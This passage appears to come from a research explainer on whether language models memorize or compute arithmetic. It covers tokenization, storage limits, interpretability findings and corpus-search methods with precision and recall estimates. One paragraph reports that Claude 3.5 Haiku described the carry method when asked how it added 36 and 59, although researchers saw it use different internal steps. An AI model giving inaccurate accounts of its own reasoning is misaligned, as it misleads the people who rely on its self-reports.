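The numbers are also small, and only 66 binomial coefficients have an upper number of 10 or less. The post-training data have 1.7 million documents, including many mathematics problems, and probably contain most of these coefficients in this notation. As with two-digit addition, a search would probably find the calculation whether or not the model could answer correctly without the copy.

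Liu and colleagues present the example as a way of "understanding how LMs learned to carry out arithmetic operations". The match shows that the model could have learned this step from a document that spells it out. It covers only one step, so it doesn't show that the competition problem had leaked into the training data. The model would give 210 whether it recalled the answer or calculated it correctly. If the document had contained a mistake, such as 201, and the model had repeated it, the evidence for recall would be much stronger.

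## What digit tokenization does to the claim that an answer was memorized

A claim that a model memorized "347+231=578" could mean that the model stored the whole equation, or a link from two number tokens to an answer token. It could also mean that the model stored only small facts, such as that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5, and built the answer from them.

| What the model might store | Example | Entries in a full table |
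|---|---|---|
| a whole equation | 482915+436327=919242 | 810 billion for six-digit numbers |
| one answer token for two number tokens | 347 and 231 give 578 | 810,000 for three-digit numbers |
| a one-digit fact | 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5 | 100 |

A corpus search can directly test only the first of these. Any large corpus contains all 100 one-digit sums many times, so a search for them always succeeds and provides no evidence either way. The model's tokenizer determines whether the middle row is possible.

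### One answer token or three

A language model generates text, and is corrected in training, one token at a time. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the tokenizer therefore determines how much of an answer the model has to produce in a single step. OLMo 2 and Llama 3 read "347+231=" as four tokens and have to produce 578 as one token. Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 read it as eight tokens and produce 5, 7 and 8 in three steps, so they can use the earlier digits when producing the later ones.

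A random guess at a three-digit answer is right one time in 1,000 whether the model writes it as one token or as three single-digit tokens, since (1/10)<sup>3</sup> is 1/1,000. But if the model writes 579 and only the 9 is wrong, the feedback on a single token shows only that the token was wrong, while feedback on each digit also shows that the 5 and the 7 were right.

To find out whether reading or writing matters more, the team trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition and varied the tokens of the question and the answer separately. The numbers ran backwards, units first, so that each digit of the answer depended only on columns the model had already reached. These are the average accuracies of the five best saved versions of each model:

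| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| single digits | single digits | 100% |
| single digits | whole number | 98.9% |
| whole numbers | single digits | 98.6% |
| whole numbers | whole number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how the answer is tokenized. Their training curves support this better than their table does. In the curves, models that output the answer in single digits learned in much the same way regardless of how the question was tokenized, but in the table, the best versions of the two mixed designs had nearly equal results.

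The models also differed internally. The team tried to read each digit of the result from the model's internal state at the equals sign, before the model had written anything. By the last layer, all three digits were readable in models that wrote whole numbers, but only the first was readable in models that wrote single digits. When numbers are in the usual order, a carry can affect the first digit, so the model has to look ahead. In that case, the team could read the second digit 29% or 69% of the time, depending on how the model read the question, compared with 10% by chance.

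OLMo 2 could store a single link from 347 and 231 to 578, which could naturally be called a memorized answer. Qwen 2 produces 578 in several steps, so it might recall the 5 and calculate the 7. A claim that one of these models memorizes more arithmetic than the other may partly reflect this difference, and papers seldom allow for it. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that the team surveyed, 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models of both kinds without saying so.

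Irregular tokenization makes it even harder to tell which units a model might have memorized. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) give the example of a tokenizer that splits 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2. A stored fact about 32 would help with 132 but not with 232. After fine-tuning on 1,000 addition problems, their model scored zero on numbers of five or more digits when they were tokenized irregularly. It did much better when spaces forced each digit into its own token.

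### How large a table of sums would have to be

A random six-digit sum is unlikely to be in Olmo 3's post-training data because there are so many possible ordered pairs of numbers. The number of pairs also limits how many sums a model can have memorized whole. The table below assumes one token per digit.

| Digits in each number | Ordered pairs | Tokens per equation | Tokens for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
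| 2 | 8,100 | 8 or 9 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 81 million | 14 or 15 | 1.2 billion |
| 6 | 810 billion | 20 or 21 | over 16 trillion |

The index of OLMo 2's training data also uses one token per digit and has about 4.6 trillion tokens. A corpus of that size could hold less than a third of all six-digit additions, even if it contained nothing else and each appeared only once. Counting a + b and b + a as one addition cuts the total to about 8 trillion tokens, which is still too many. All the four-digit additions would take up about 0.03% of the corpus.

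OLMo 2's own tokenizer groups digits in threes, which shortens a six-digit equation to eight or nine tokens. The full table of these equations then needs about 7 trillion tokens, but the main training data also comes to fewer tokens, 3.9 trillion.

A second limit on memorization is the model's storage capacity, which doesn't depend on tokenization or spelling. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has 112 billion bits. That is less than one bit for each possible addition of two six-digit numbers, and each six- or seven-digit answer needs about 20 bits. The answers to all four-digit additions would need about 1.1 billion bits, or 1% of the model.

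Given these limits, Olmo 3 can't have looked up most of the random six-digit additions it solved, but it could still have memorized a particular one. People probably write 123456+654321=777777 far more often than most sums of that length, and a model may well have stored it.

The limits also don't show how a model does four-digit addition. A table of all 81 million sums would fit, but the model could have learned it only if the corpus contained most of those sums, and nobody has shown that any corpus does. A table of smaller parts would be easier to learn. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes, a six-digit number is two tokens, and a model could add two such numbers using a table of the million possible pairs of groups and a way to handle the carry.

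### Why a later digit can look retrieved

Checking the answer to a sum token by token with infini-gram can make almost any digit look retrieved. A researcher may use this method because most long equations aren't in the corpus. For each token, they use infini-gram to find the longest piece of preceding text that the corpus contains and see what follows it there.

Take 482915+436327=919242, with one token per digit. When the method reaches the second digit of the answer, the corpus probably has no copy of everything before it, so the method searches for a shorter piece, in the worst case just "=9". Any large corpus contains "=9" a huge number of times, followed by every possible digit. The search finds "=91", but it would also have found "=97" if the model had written that by mistake.

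When a model generates the last digit of 919242, the text before it may end in "=91924". Suppose this string occurs once in the corpus, in an unrelated calculation. Only one digit follows it there, so that digit seems certain to come next. If the digit is effectively random, it agrees with the model's digit one time in ten, and the model then appears to have copied it. With three-digit tokens, the answer is 919 followed by 242, and a random token would agree only one time in 1,000, so the tokenizer changes how often this false sign of retrieval appears. A match is evidence that the model retrieved a digit of the sum only if it extends back to the start of the first number.

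Answers of different lengths cause a related problem when researchers judge memorization by a model's confidence. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software for studying how small models learn the 81 sums from 1+1 to 9+9. Some possible answers begin with another possible answer, as 20 begins with 2.

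Suppose someone asks a model for 11+9, and the model writes its answer one digit at a time. It assigns a probability of 90% to 2 as the first digit. After the 2, it assigns 95% to 0 and 2% to ending the answer. After 20, it assigns 99% to ending the answer.

| Way of scoring | Score for 2 | Score for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| probability of the digits alone | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| average per token (geometric mean) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
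| probability of the digits and then the end | 0.02 | 0.85 |

The first method ranks 2 above 20 even though the model almost never stops after the 2. This order never changes, because every answer that begins with 2, including 20, adds to the score for 2. Averaging corrects the order in this example, but the two scores sum to more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities of two competing answers.

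Marques and colleagues used averages in the first version of their software. The current version ends every answer with a line break and scores that too, so the model can't be credited with 2 when it was about to write 20. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes has separate tokens for 2 and 20, but the problem remains for longer numbers. For example, it splits 2000 into 200 and 0, so 2000 begins with the token for 200.

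### What commas did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Models' mistakes are some of the best evidence that they calculate. *Tokenization counts* tested March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Both models group digits in threes from the left, and commas make the groups line up from the right:

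| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 , 302 , 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 , 529 , 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 , 831 , 536 |

Without commas, the first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry. The answer's first token holds only three of these digits, so the final 3 moves into the next token. This happens when the answer is longer than both numbers, and on these problems GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 8.25%. In about 91% of them, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, GPT-3.5 did about as well without commas as with them.

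Recalling stored equations would not explain why the model tends to fail at the fourth digit. The number of carries had no clear effect, although carrying makes sums harder for people. The researchers took the regular errors as a sign of an underlying algorithm that works badly when the tokens don't line up.

Accuracy stayed about as high when the researchers replaced the commas with other characters, writing 8302080 as 8#302#080. Hardly any training document can contain sums in that form, so the gain probably didn't come from numbers with commas being more common in the training data. It didn't come from having more tokens either, because accuracy didn't improve when the separators kept the digits grouped from the left.

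The gap narrowed in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that some newer models, including OpenAI's latest open ones, also group digits, so alignment can still matter.

*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 on 336 calculations in several formats. Some of these models were at least as accurate with commas as with plain digits, but Gemini was less accurate with commas. Gemini's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so commas can't improve how the digits are grouped. The earlier study used different problems, so comparing the two can't show whether the benefit of commas has shrunk.

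Changing the digits themselves had a much larger effect. Writing the same calculations in other scripts, such as Devanagari, Thai or Tamil, lowered accuracy by an average of about 66% to 87%, depending on the model. Yet in a separate test, the models converted such numbers into ordinary digits correctly 77% to 92% of the time.

It seems likely that the models could already do the calculation but the mixed prompt failed to trigger it. Accuracy rose substantially when the prompt gave the word for the operation, such as "plus", in a language that uses the script, and it rose most when the prompt included a list matching each digit to its ordinary form. The training data can hardly contain most of these sums in Tamil digits, with or without a Tamil word for "plus", so these gains are hard to explain if the models only know sums in the form in which they saw them.

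### Digit-by-digit work inside models with whole-number tokens

OLMo 2 could in principle store one answer token for each pair of three-digit numbers. But *Modular Arithmetic* found that in OLMo 2 and two Llama 3 models, some groups of neurons responded mainly to the units digits of the two numbers, others to the tens, and others to the hundreds.

The researchers tested this by moving activity from one calculation to another. They ran a model on 347+231, which is 578, and on 261+512, which is 773. They then repeated the first calculation but gave the units neurons the values they had in the second. If these neurons handle only the units, the answer should change from 578 to 573. This is how often such swaps changed the intended digit and left the other two alone, in 200 pairs of additions:

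| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

If a model looked up 578 as an indivisible answer to 347 + 231, a swap probably couldn't replace only the 8. So these models seem to work with parts smaller than their own tokens. But the swaps failed about half the time in OLMo 2, and more often in the largest model. The groups of neurons are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, they together contained about 60% of the neurons in the layers studied.

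None of these sums had a carry. In another test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers used a second sum whose units digits produce a carry, such as 347+415. The model's answer mostly changed from 578 to 572 rather than 582, so the carry seems to depend on some other part of the model.

Gemma 2, which generates numbers one digit at a time, showed a different pattern at the equals sign. It had a large group for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens that faded in later layers, and none for the units. This fits the finding that a model mainly prepares the digit it will output next.

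In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found a mixture of methods. One path estimated the size of the sum, at roughly 92. Another found the last digit using something like a lookup table, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not what the researchers had seen. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts this mixture with small models trained only on arithmetic, which can learn a single procedure for numbers of many digits.

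The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model used the entry to predict the year. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Citations like this may have helped to train the entry, and a search for "6+9=15" or "36+59=95" would not find them.

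### Is combining stored digit facts retrieval?

Claude's answer to 36+59 can be described as retrieval. During training, the model stored the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, and it looked that fact up rather than working it out. Without it, the model would probably have got the last digit wrong. Someone who holds that language models only recombine what they have seen could cite this circuit as an example.

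But the model uses the same stored fact for 36+59, 1286+349 and the year of a journal volume. To do so, it has to pick out the last digits, find the right entry and combine the result with an estimate of the sum's size. That procedure would work equally well if no document contained "36+59=95", so the model computed the answer in the usual sense of the word, just as people compute a sum on paper using one-digit sums they know by heart.

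The second description is more useful for judging a corpus search. If any use of a stored fact counted as retrieval, every correct sum would count as retrieved, and no search result could count against the claim that an answer was retrieved. Evidence can contradict the claim that the model retrieved the equation, and it can also contradict the claim that the model has a stored entry for 6 and 9.

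A model's mistakes could help tell these two claims apart. A model that stored one wrong equation should fail on that equation and do well on nearby ones. A model with a faulty entry for 6 and 9 should get many sums with those last digits wrong, whether or not they were in the training data.

### Unusual bases and invented sums

Another test for memorized equations uses arithmetic that the training data are unlikely to contain. Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a 220-million-parameter language model from Google, on addition in base 2, 3, 10 and 19. Web pages have many decimal sums and perhaps some binary ones, but very few in base 19. They marked each digit's place in the number so that irregular tokens couldn't interfere.

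The numbers were as large as 15-digit decimal numbers, which take about 50 digits in base 2 and 12 in base 19. Every model received 1,000 examples. The researchers also trained a model of the same design without first training it on ordinary text.

| Base | Model trained on ordinary text first | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0% |
| 19 | 97.6% | 0% |

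If the earlier training helped by supplying decimal sums to recall, base 10 should stand out, but it doesn't. The researchers conclude that training on ordinary text helps in some way other than simple memorization, though their results don't show how.

The experiment also can't rule out that T5 learned a whole table of digit facts during fine-tuning, even though the unusual base rules out recall of equations learned before then. Base 19 has 361 ordered pairs of digits, and 1,000 examples with numbers of up to 12 digits contain each pair about 20 times on average.

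In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) avoided the question of earlier exposure by training a very small model from scratch on binary sums of numbers from 0 to 127. They held back a quarter of the 16,384 possible sums for testing. The model learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the training set and did almost as well on the held-back sums.

They then replaced the answers with random ones of the same length, so that the model could only memorize. After 1,000 passes, it reproduced 87.8% of the training answers and showed no improvement on answers it hadn't been trained on. For this model, learning to add was far easier than memorizing even a small table of random answers.

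That is less certain for a large model, because a web corpus repeats some sums thousands of times and omits others. The held-back sums also contain no new pairs of digits, since base 2 has only four possible pairs. Maltoni and Ferrara propose that their model converts each string into a quantity, adds the quantities and converts the result back, rather than using a table of digits.

Invented arithmetic is even less likely than arithmetic in an unusual base to appear in earlier documents, because any match would be accidental. Marques and colleagues describe software for fine-tuning a model on a made-up rule with 57 of the 81 one-digit sums and testing it on the other 24. One rule adds 18 to the correct sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 if it is smaller, so 5+3 becomes 26 and 3+5 becomes 17.

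A comparison model is given the same answers in shuffled order, so no rule connects them to the sums. Its score on the 24 unseen sums shows how many a model gets right by luck. If the first model scores clearly higher, it can't have done so by recalling the unseen equations, but it may have taken the ordinary sums it already knew and added 9 or 18.

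## How to run a search whose result does not depend on one spelling

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for 400 English phrases in 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text. Infini-gram found no match for 12.3% of the phrases. The team's own exact search, which ignores capitalization and whether a word follows a space, found no match for 5.8%. More than half of infini-gram's empty results therefore came from its matching rules. The share could be higher on ordinary web text, because the team had removed all line breaks before searching.

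A researcher can avoid many of these zeros by searching for the same content in several forms and then measuring what the search still misses:

1. State the claim, and decide whether it needs the same tokens, the same characters or the same content.
2. Check which tokens the index searches for.
3. List the ways people write the text.
4. Search for strings that are certain to be in the corpus.
5. Run every variant on a token index and, if the corpus has one, on a byte index.
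6. Read a random sample of the matches.
7. Report a count for each variant.

The example below is the sum 36 + 59 = 95. The claim is that the training data contained this sum in some written form, so the search has to match the sum's content rather than one spelling of it.

### Starting with one string

In an index that uses the Llama-2 tokenizer, a token ID search for "36+59=95" is worth running both with and without the lone "▁" in front. The search without the "▁" also returns every match from the other search, so adding the two counts would count those matches twice. The difference between the counts is the number of places where the equation follows a bracket, a line break or another digit.

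Without the "▁", every character of the query is its own token, so the count should match the one from a byte index of the same corpus. If the two differ, one of the queries probably contains a mistake, such as a stray space.

Both indexes also count the string inside longer sums, such as 9536+59=9595. In a file that adds 59 to every number below 100,000, "36+59=95" occurs 12 times, and only one of these is the sum itself. The wrong sum "36+59=97" occurs 11 times there, always inside longer sums such as 9736+59=9795. Searching for a wrong answer can therefore help estimate how many matches for the right answer are spurious. The wrong answer should be one that people rarely give. 85 would be a poor choice here, because anyone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85.

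### From one string to a full set

Even a short sum has many written forms:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 36 first, 59 first | 2 |
| Addition | + without spaces, + with spaces, "plus", "and" | 4 |
| Link to the answer | = without spaces, = with spaces, "is", "equals", "make" | 5 |
| Markup of the answer | 95, `**95**`, `\boxed{95}` | 3 |
| Numbers | digits, words | 2 |

These choices combine into 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 240 strings. Nik Khah reports that an infini-gram query takes about thirty milliseconds, so searching for all 240 would take about seven seconds. But the list contains many forms that hardly anyone writes, such as "36 and 59=`**95**`", and it leaves out forms the researcher didn't think of.

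Searching the corpus itself can reveal the missing forms. Infini-gram's online service can list every token that follows a phrase, with a count for each. For "36 + 59", the list might include an equals sign, "is", a question mark and single digits. The digits would show that the 59 is sometimes the start of a longer number, such as 590. The list is exact for phrases that occur up to 1,000 times. For more common phrases, the service estimates it from 1,000 occurrences.

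The researcher can therefore search for the first half of the sum, see what follows it, and extend only the versions that lead to 95. These 16 strings are a reasonable starting set:

| Kind | Strings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | "36+59" and "36 + 59", in both orders | 4 |
| Digits with "plus" | "36 plus 59", in both orders | 2 |
| Number words | "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", in both orders, with and without a capital | 4 |
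| Digits with "and" | "36 and 59" followed by "is 95", "equals 95" or "make 95", in both orders | 6 |

The strings with "and" include the answer because "36 and 59" alone would match phrases like "women between 36 and 59". The set covers 126 of the 240 forms, as well as any continuation that the table doesn't list, such as "What is 36 + 59?" followed by the answer on the next line. The researcher has to decide in advance whether that example counts as stating the sum.

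The set does not cover sums in columns or tables, other languages, or the same fact written as 95 − 36 = 59. Someone who expects many worksheets in the corpus should add a column format before adding rarer wordings.

### Checking that each query works

A control sentence like Nik Khah's tests only the connection. To reveal a mistake in a query's format, a control needs the same format as the variant being searched, with a sum that is almost certainly in the data. "2 + 2 = 4" tests the spaced version, "2 plus 2 is 4" tests the version with "plus", and "two plus two is four" tests number words. If one of these returns zero, the researcher should suspect the query before concluding that nobody writes sums that way.

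The program that sends the queries also needs to check for errors. When an infini-gram query fails, the reply contains an error message and no count. A program that fills in missing counts with zeros would record the failed query as evidence that the string is absent.

Researchers also need to search for strings they assume are absent. Nik Khah replaced words in twelve famous lines with near-synonyms, trying to create sentences the models had not seen. Two of the twelve were already in the corpus because other people had written the same variants.

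### Joining variants without counting a match twice

The counts for several variants can be added if no variant contains another. For example, "36 + 59 = 95" and "36 + 59 is 95" can't both match at the same place. But "The sum of 36 and 59 is 95" contains "36 and 59 is 95", so the search should include only the shorter string.

Infini-gram allows at most four terms per OR group, so 16 variants need four groups, whose counts can be added. Running 16 separate queries gives the same total and also shows how common each variant is. Separate queries are the only option in infini-gram mini.

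OR is more useful combined with AND, for example to find any form of the question near any form of the answer. If the question has more than four forms, it needs two groups, and inclusion–exclusion gives the total, as it did for Jia and colleagues. Suppose 40 documents match the first group near the answer, 25 match the second, and 5 match both. The total is 40 + 25 − 5 = 60 documents. With many groups, it is easier to retrieve the matching documents and list their index numbers, which are fixed for each document. Counting the entries after removing duplicates gives the number of documents, which can be smaller than the number of occurrences.

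For two-digit sums, this method is unreliable, because the online service only samples numbers as common as 95.

### Reading a sample of the matches

*Precision* is the share of matches that express what the researcher wanted to find. To estimate it, someone has to read some of the matches in context.

The sample of matches has to be random because Infini-gram sorts matches by the text that follows them, so neighbouring matches often come from copies of the same page. The first 50 matches could all be copies of one worksheet on 50 websites. The service returns the first and last rank of the matches in each part of the index, so a program can draw ranks at random from all the ranges combined and then retrieve up to 10,000 tokens of each document. Infini-gram mini works the same way and shows up to 10,000 characters on each side of a match.

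Sampling each variant separately is better than drawing one sample from all the matches, because some variants produce many more spurious matches than others. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| String | Matches | Read | Genuine | Estimated genuine matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 600 | 50 | 50 | 600 |
| 36+59=95 | 400 | 50 | 40 | 320 |
| 59 + 36 = 95 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
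| 59+36=95 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 36 plus 59 is 95 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,200** | **200** | **190** | **1,120** |

Overall precision is 1,120 / 1,200, or about 93%. The spurious matches all come from the version without spaces, perhaps because the corpus includes a computer-generated file of longer sums. A search for "36+59=97" would test this explanation, and should return about 80 matches if it is right.

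### Estimating what the search missed

*Recall* is the share of all genuine occurrences that the search found. A researcher can't measure recall by reading the matches, because they don't include the occurrences the search missed. The researcher needs a set of known occurrences found by another method.

A particular sum, such as 36 + 59, may be too rare to measure recall directly, but other sums are written in the same ways. A researcher can instead read a random sample of pages about arithmetic, write down every two-digit addition, and check whether the variant set would have found each one if its numbers were 36 and 59. The pages must not come from a search for the variants themselves, since that would make the recall look too high. It also helps to take only one sum from each page, because sums on the same page usually have the same format.

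Suppose the researcher collects 100 such sums and the set would have found 70 of them. The recall is then about 70%, and the corrected count is

raw count × precision / recall = 1,200 × 0.933 / 0.70 ≈ 1,600.

The raw count was too low by a quarter. With only 100 known sums, the true recall could plausibly be from 60% to 78%, so the corrected count could be from about 1,400 to 1,900. Collecting more known sums would narrow this range more than reading more matches would.

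The estimate also depends on where the sample came from. Pages that contain the word "addition" may have a higher proportion of worksheets and a lower proportion of conversations than the whole corpus.

### How much a zero rules out

If every variant returns zero matches, the corpus probably doesn't contain many copies of the sum, but it could still contain some in another form.

If each copy has a probability *r* of being in a form that the search covers, and the copies are independent, the chance of missing all *N* copies is

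(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With a recall of 70%, the search would miss both copies of a string that appears twice 9% of the time, and all three copies of one that appears three times 2.7% of the time. If the search finds nothing, a researcher who accepts a 5% risk of error could therefore conclude that the corpus has at most two copies.

Copies are often not independent. A website may print the same sum in columns on a thousand worksheets, and a search for one-line equations would miss all of them. The upper limit therefore applies only to the kinds of text in the sample used to measure recall. If that sample had no tables, finding no matches sets no limit on how often the sum appears in tables. A report should say "no matches for these 16 strings in this index" and list the formats the search did not cover.

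If someone reads 50 random matches for a string and finds no genuine ones, the true share of genuine matches could still be almost 6%. For a string with 100,000 matches, that would be nearly 6,000 genuine occurrences.

### Software that accepts similar wording

Some search tools look for similar wording automatically. Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMatcha*, use embeddings of single words, called word vectors, so that words with similar uses can match. For the query "homemade bombs", their program does the following:

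1. It finds all the words in its vocabulary that are similar enough to "homemade", and all those similar enough to "bombs".
2. It looks up where each of these words occurs in the corpus.
3. It keeps the places where a word from the first list comes directly before a word from the second.

In 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia, an exact search found 107 matches for this query. SoftMatcha found 1,473, including "home-made grenades". SoftMatcha's English searches took about a tenth of a second, compared with five thousandths of a second for exact matching.

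SoftMatcha 2 extends the method to much larger corpora by using a sorted index like infini-gram's. The program builds possible matches one word at a time and drops any beginning that doesn't occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. It also allows extra or missing words, with a smaller penalty for common ones such as "the". On the 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of tolerant searches finished within 0.28 seconds. For exact searches, 95% finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for infini-gram. The index takes 21.6 terabytes, including the text, and a query can have at most 12 tokens.

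The tool lists each wording with its own count, which makes it useful for finding variants. It found 838 exact matches for "olympics gold medalist" and 95,816 for "olympic gold medalist". A search for only the first wording would have found less than 1% of the combined total.

Yoneda and colleagues also compared the tools on paraphrases. GPT-5.4 rewrote 400 sentences, and each tool had to identify the source of each sentence among 10,000 documents. SoftMatcha 2 was right 84.3% of the time and infini-gram 65.5%. BM25, the standard ranking formula that OLMoTrace uses, reached 82.8% without considering word order. A much simpler tool may therefore be almost as good at finding a rewritten document.

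Numbers are a weak point, because different numbers have similar vectors. In the original SoftMatcha, "Theorem 1" also matches "Theorem 3". The problem shows up again in a contamination test of SoftMatcha 2. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark questions, and the tolerant search flagged 36 more. The team read all 36 and sorted them into three groups:

| Result of reading | Questions |
|---|---|
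| Same question in slightly different words | 18 |
| Same kind of question with other details, usually numbers | 11 |
| False match | 7 |

Yoneda and colleagues count the first two groups as correct, which gives 81% precision. For someone looking for a particular calculation, only the first group counts, so precision is 50%. One of the matches for "What is 123 / 8?" was a page about 163/4.

The labels are not entirely consistent. The team counted the page about 163/4 as a real leak of the question's template, but counted a page about 30 and 56 as a false match for a question about the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55. Having two readers independently apply a written rule for what counts as a genuine match would reveal such inconsistencies.

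SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it can't connect "U.S." with "United States" and probably wouldn't connect "make" with "add up to". For arithmetic, its best use is to collect wordings, whatever numbers they contain. The researcher can then put 36, 59 and 95 into each wording and count its occurrences with an exact search.

### What to report

Another researcher should be able to repeat the search and get the same counts. For the example sum, the report could include these details:

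| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and level of sameness | the sum appears in any one-line form; same content |
| Corpus, index name and date of search | DCLM-baseline, `v4_dclm-baseline_llama`, with the date |
| Training stages not covered | code and mathematics sources, mid-training, post-training |
| Index tokenizer | Llama-2, one token per digit |
| Queries | all 16 strings as typed, their extensions, and the token IDs |
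| Normalization | none, or the rules applied to the query and to the corpus |
| Counts | one for each variant, including the zeros |
| Settings for AND searches | window size, sampling threshold, whether the count is an estimate |
| Controls | "2 + 2 = 4" in each format, "36+59=97", and their counts |
| Precision | number of matches read, how they were chosen, rule for "genuine" |
| Recall | source of the known sums, number found, formats not tested |

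The exact index name matters because one corpus can have several versions. Jia and colleagues, for instance, give the full names of both their indexes, so readers can tell that they used version 1.7 of Dolma.

Online indexes can also change or disappear. According to infini-gram's *CHANGELOG*, the developers planned to retire the index of Dolma version 1.6 in July 2024, and they had renamed a field in every query the month before. The current list includes only a sample of that version. A researcher can guard against this by saving the matching passages along with the counts. Nik Khah published the sentences, both sets of counts and the code, so others can check the analysis even if the online service changes.

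Some services make changes to their index easier to notice. Infini-News, a search service for news articles at the University of Graz, returns its index version with every count. If someone later requests the matches with an outdated version number, the service returns an error instead of documents from the new index.
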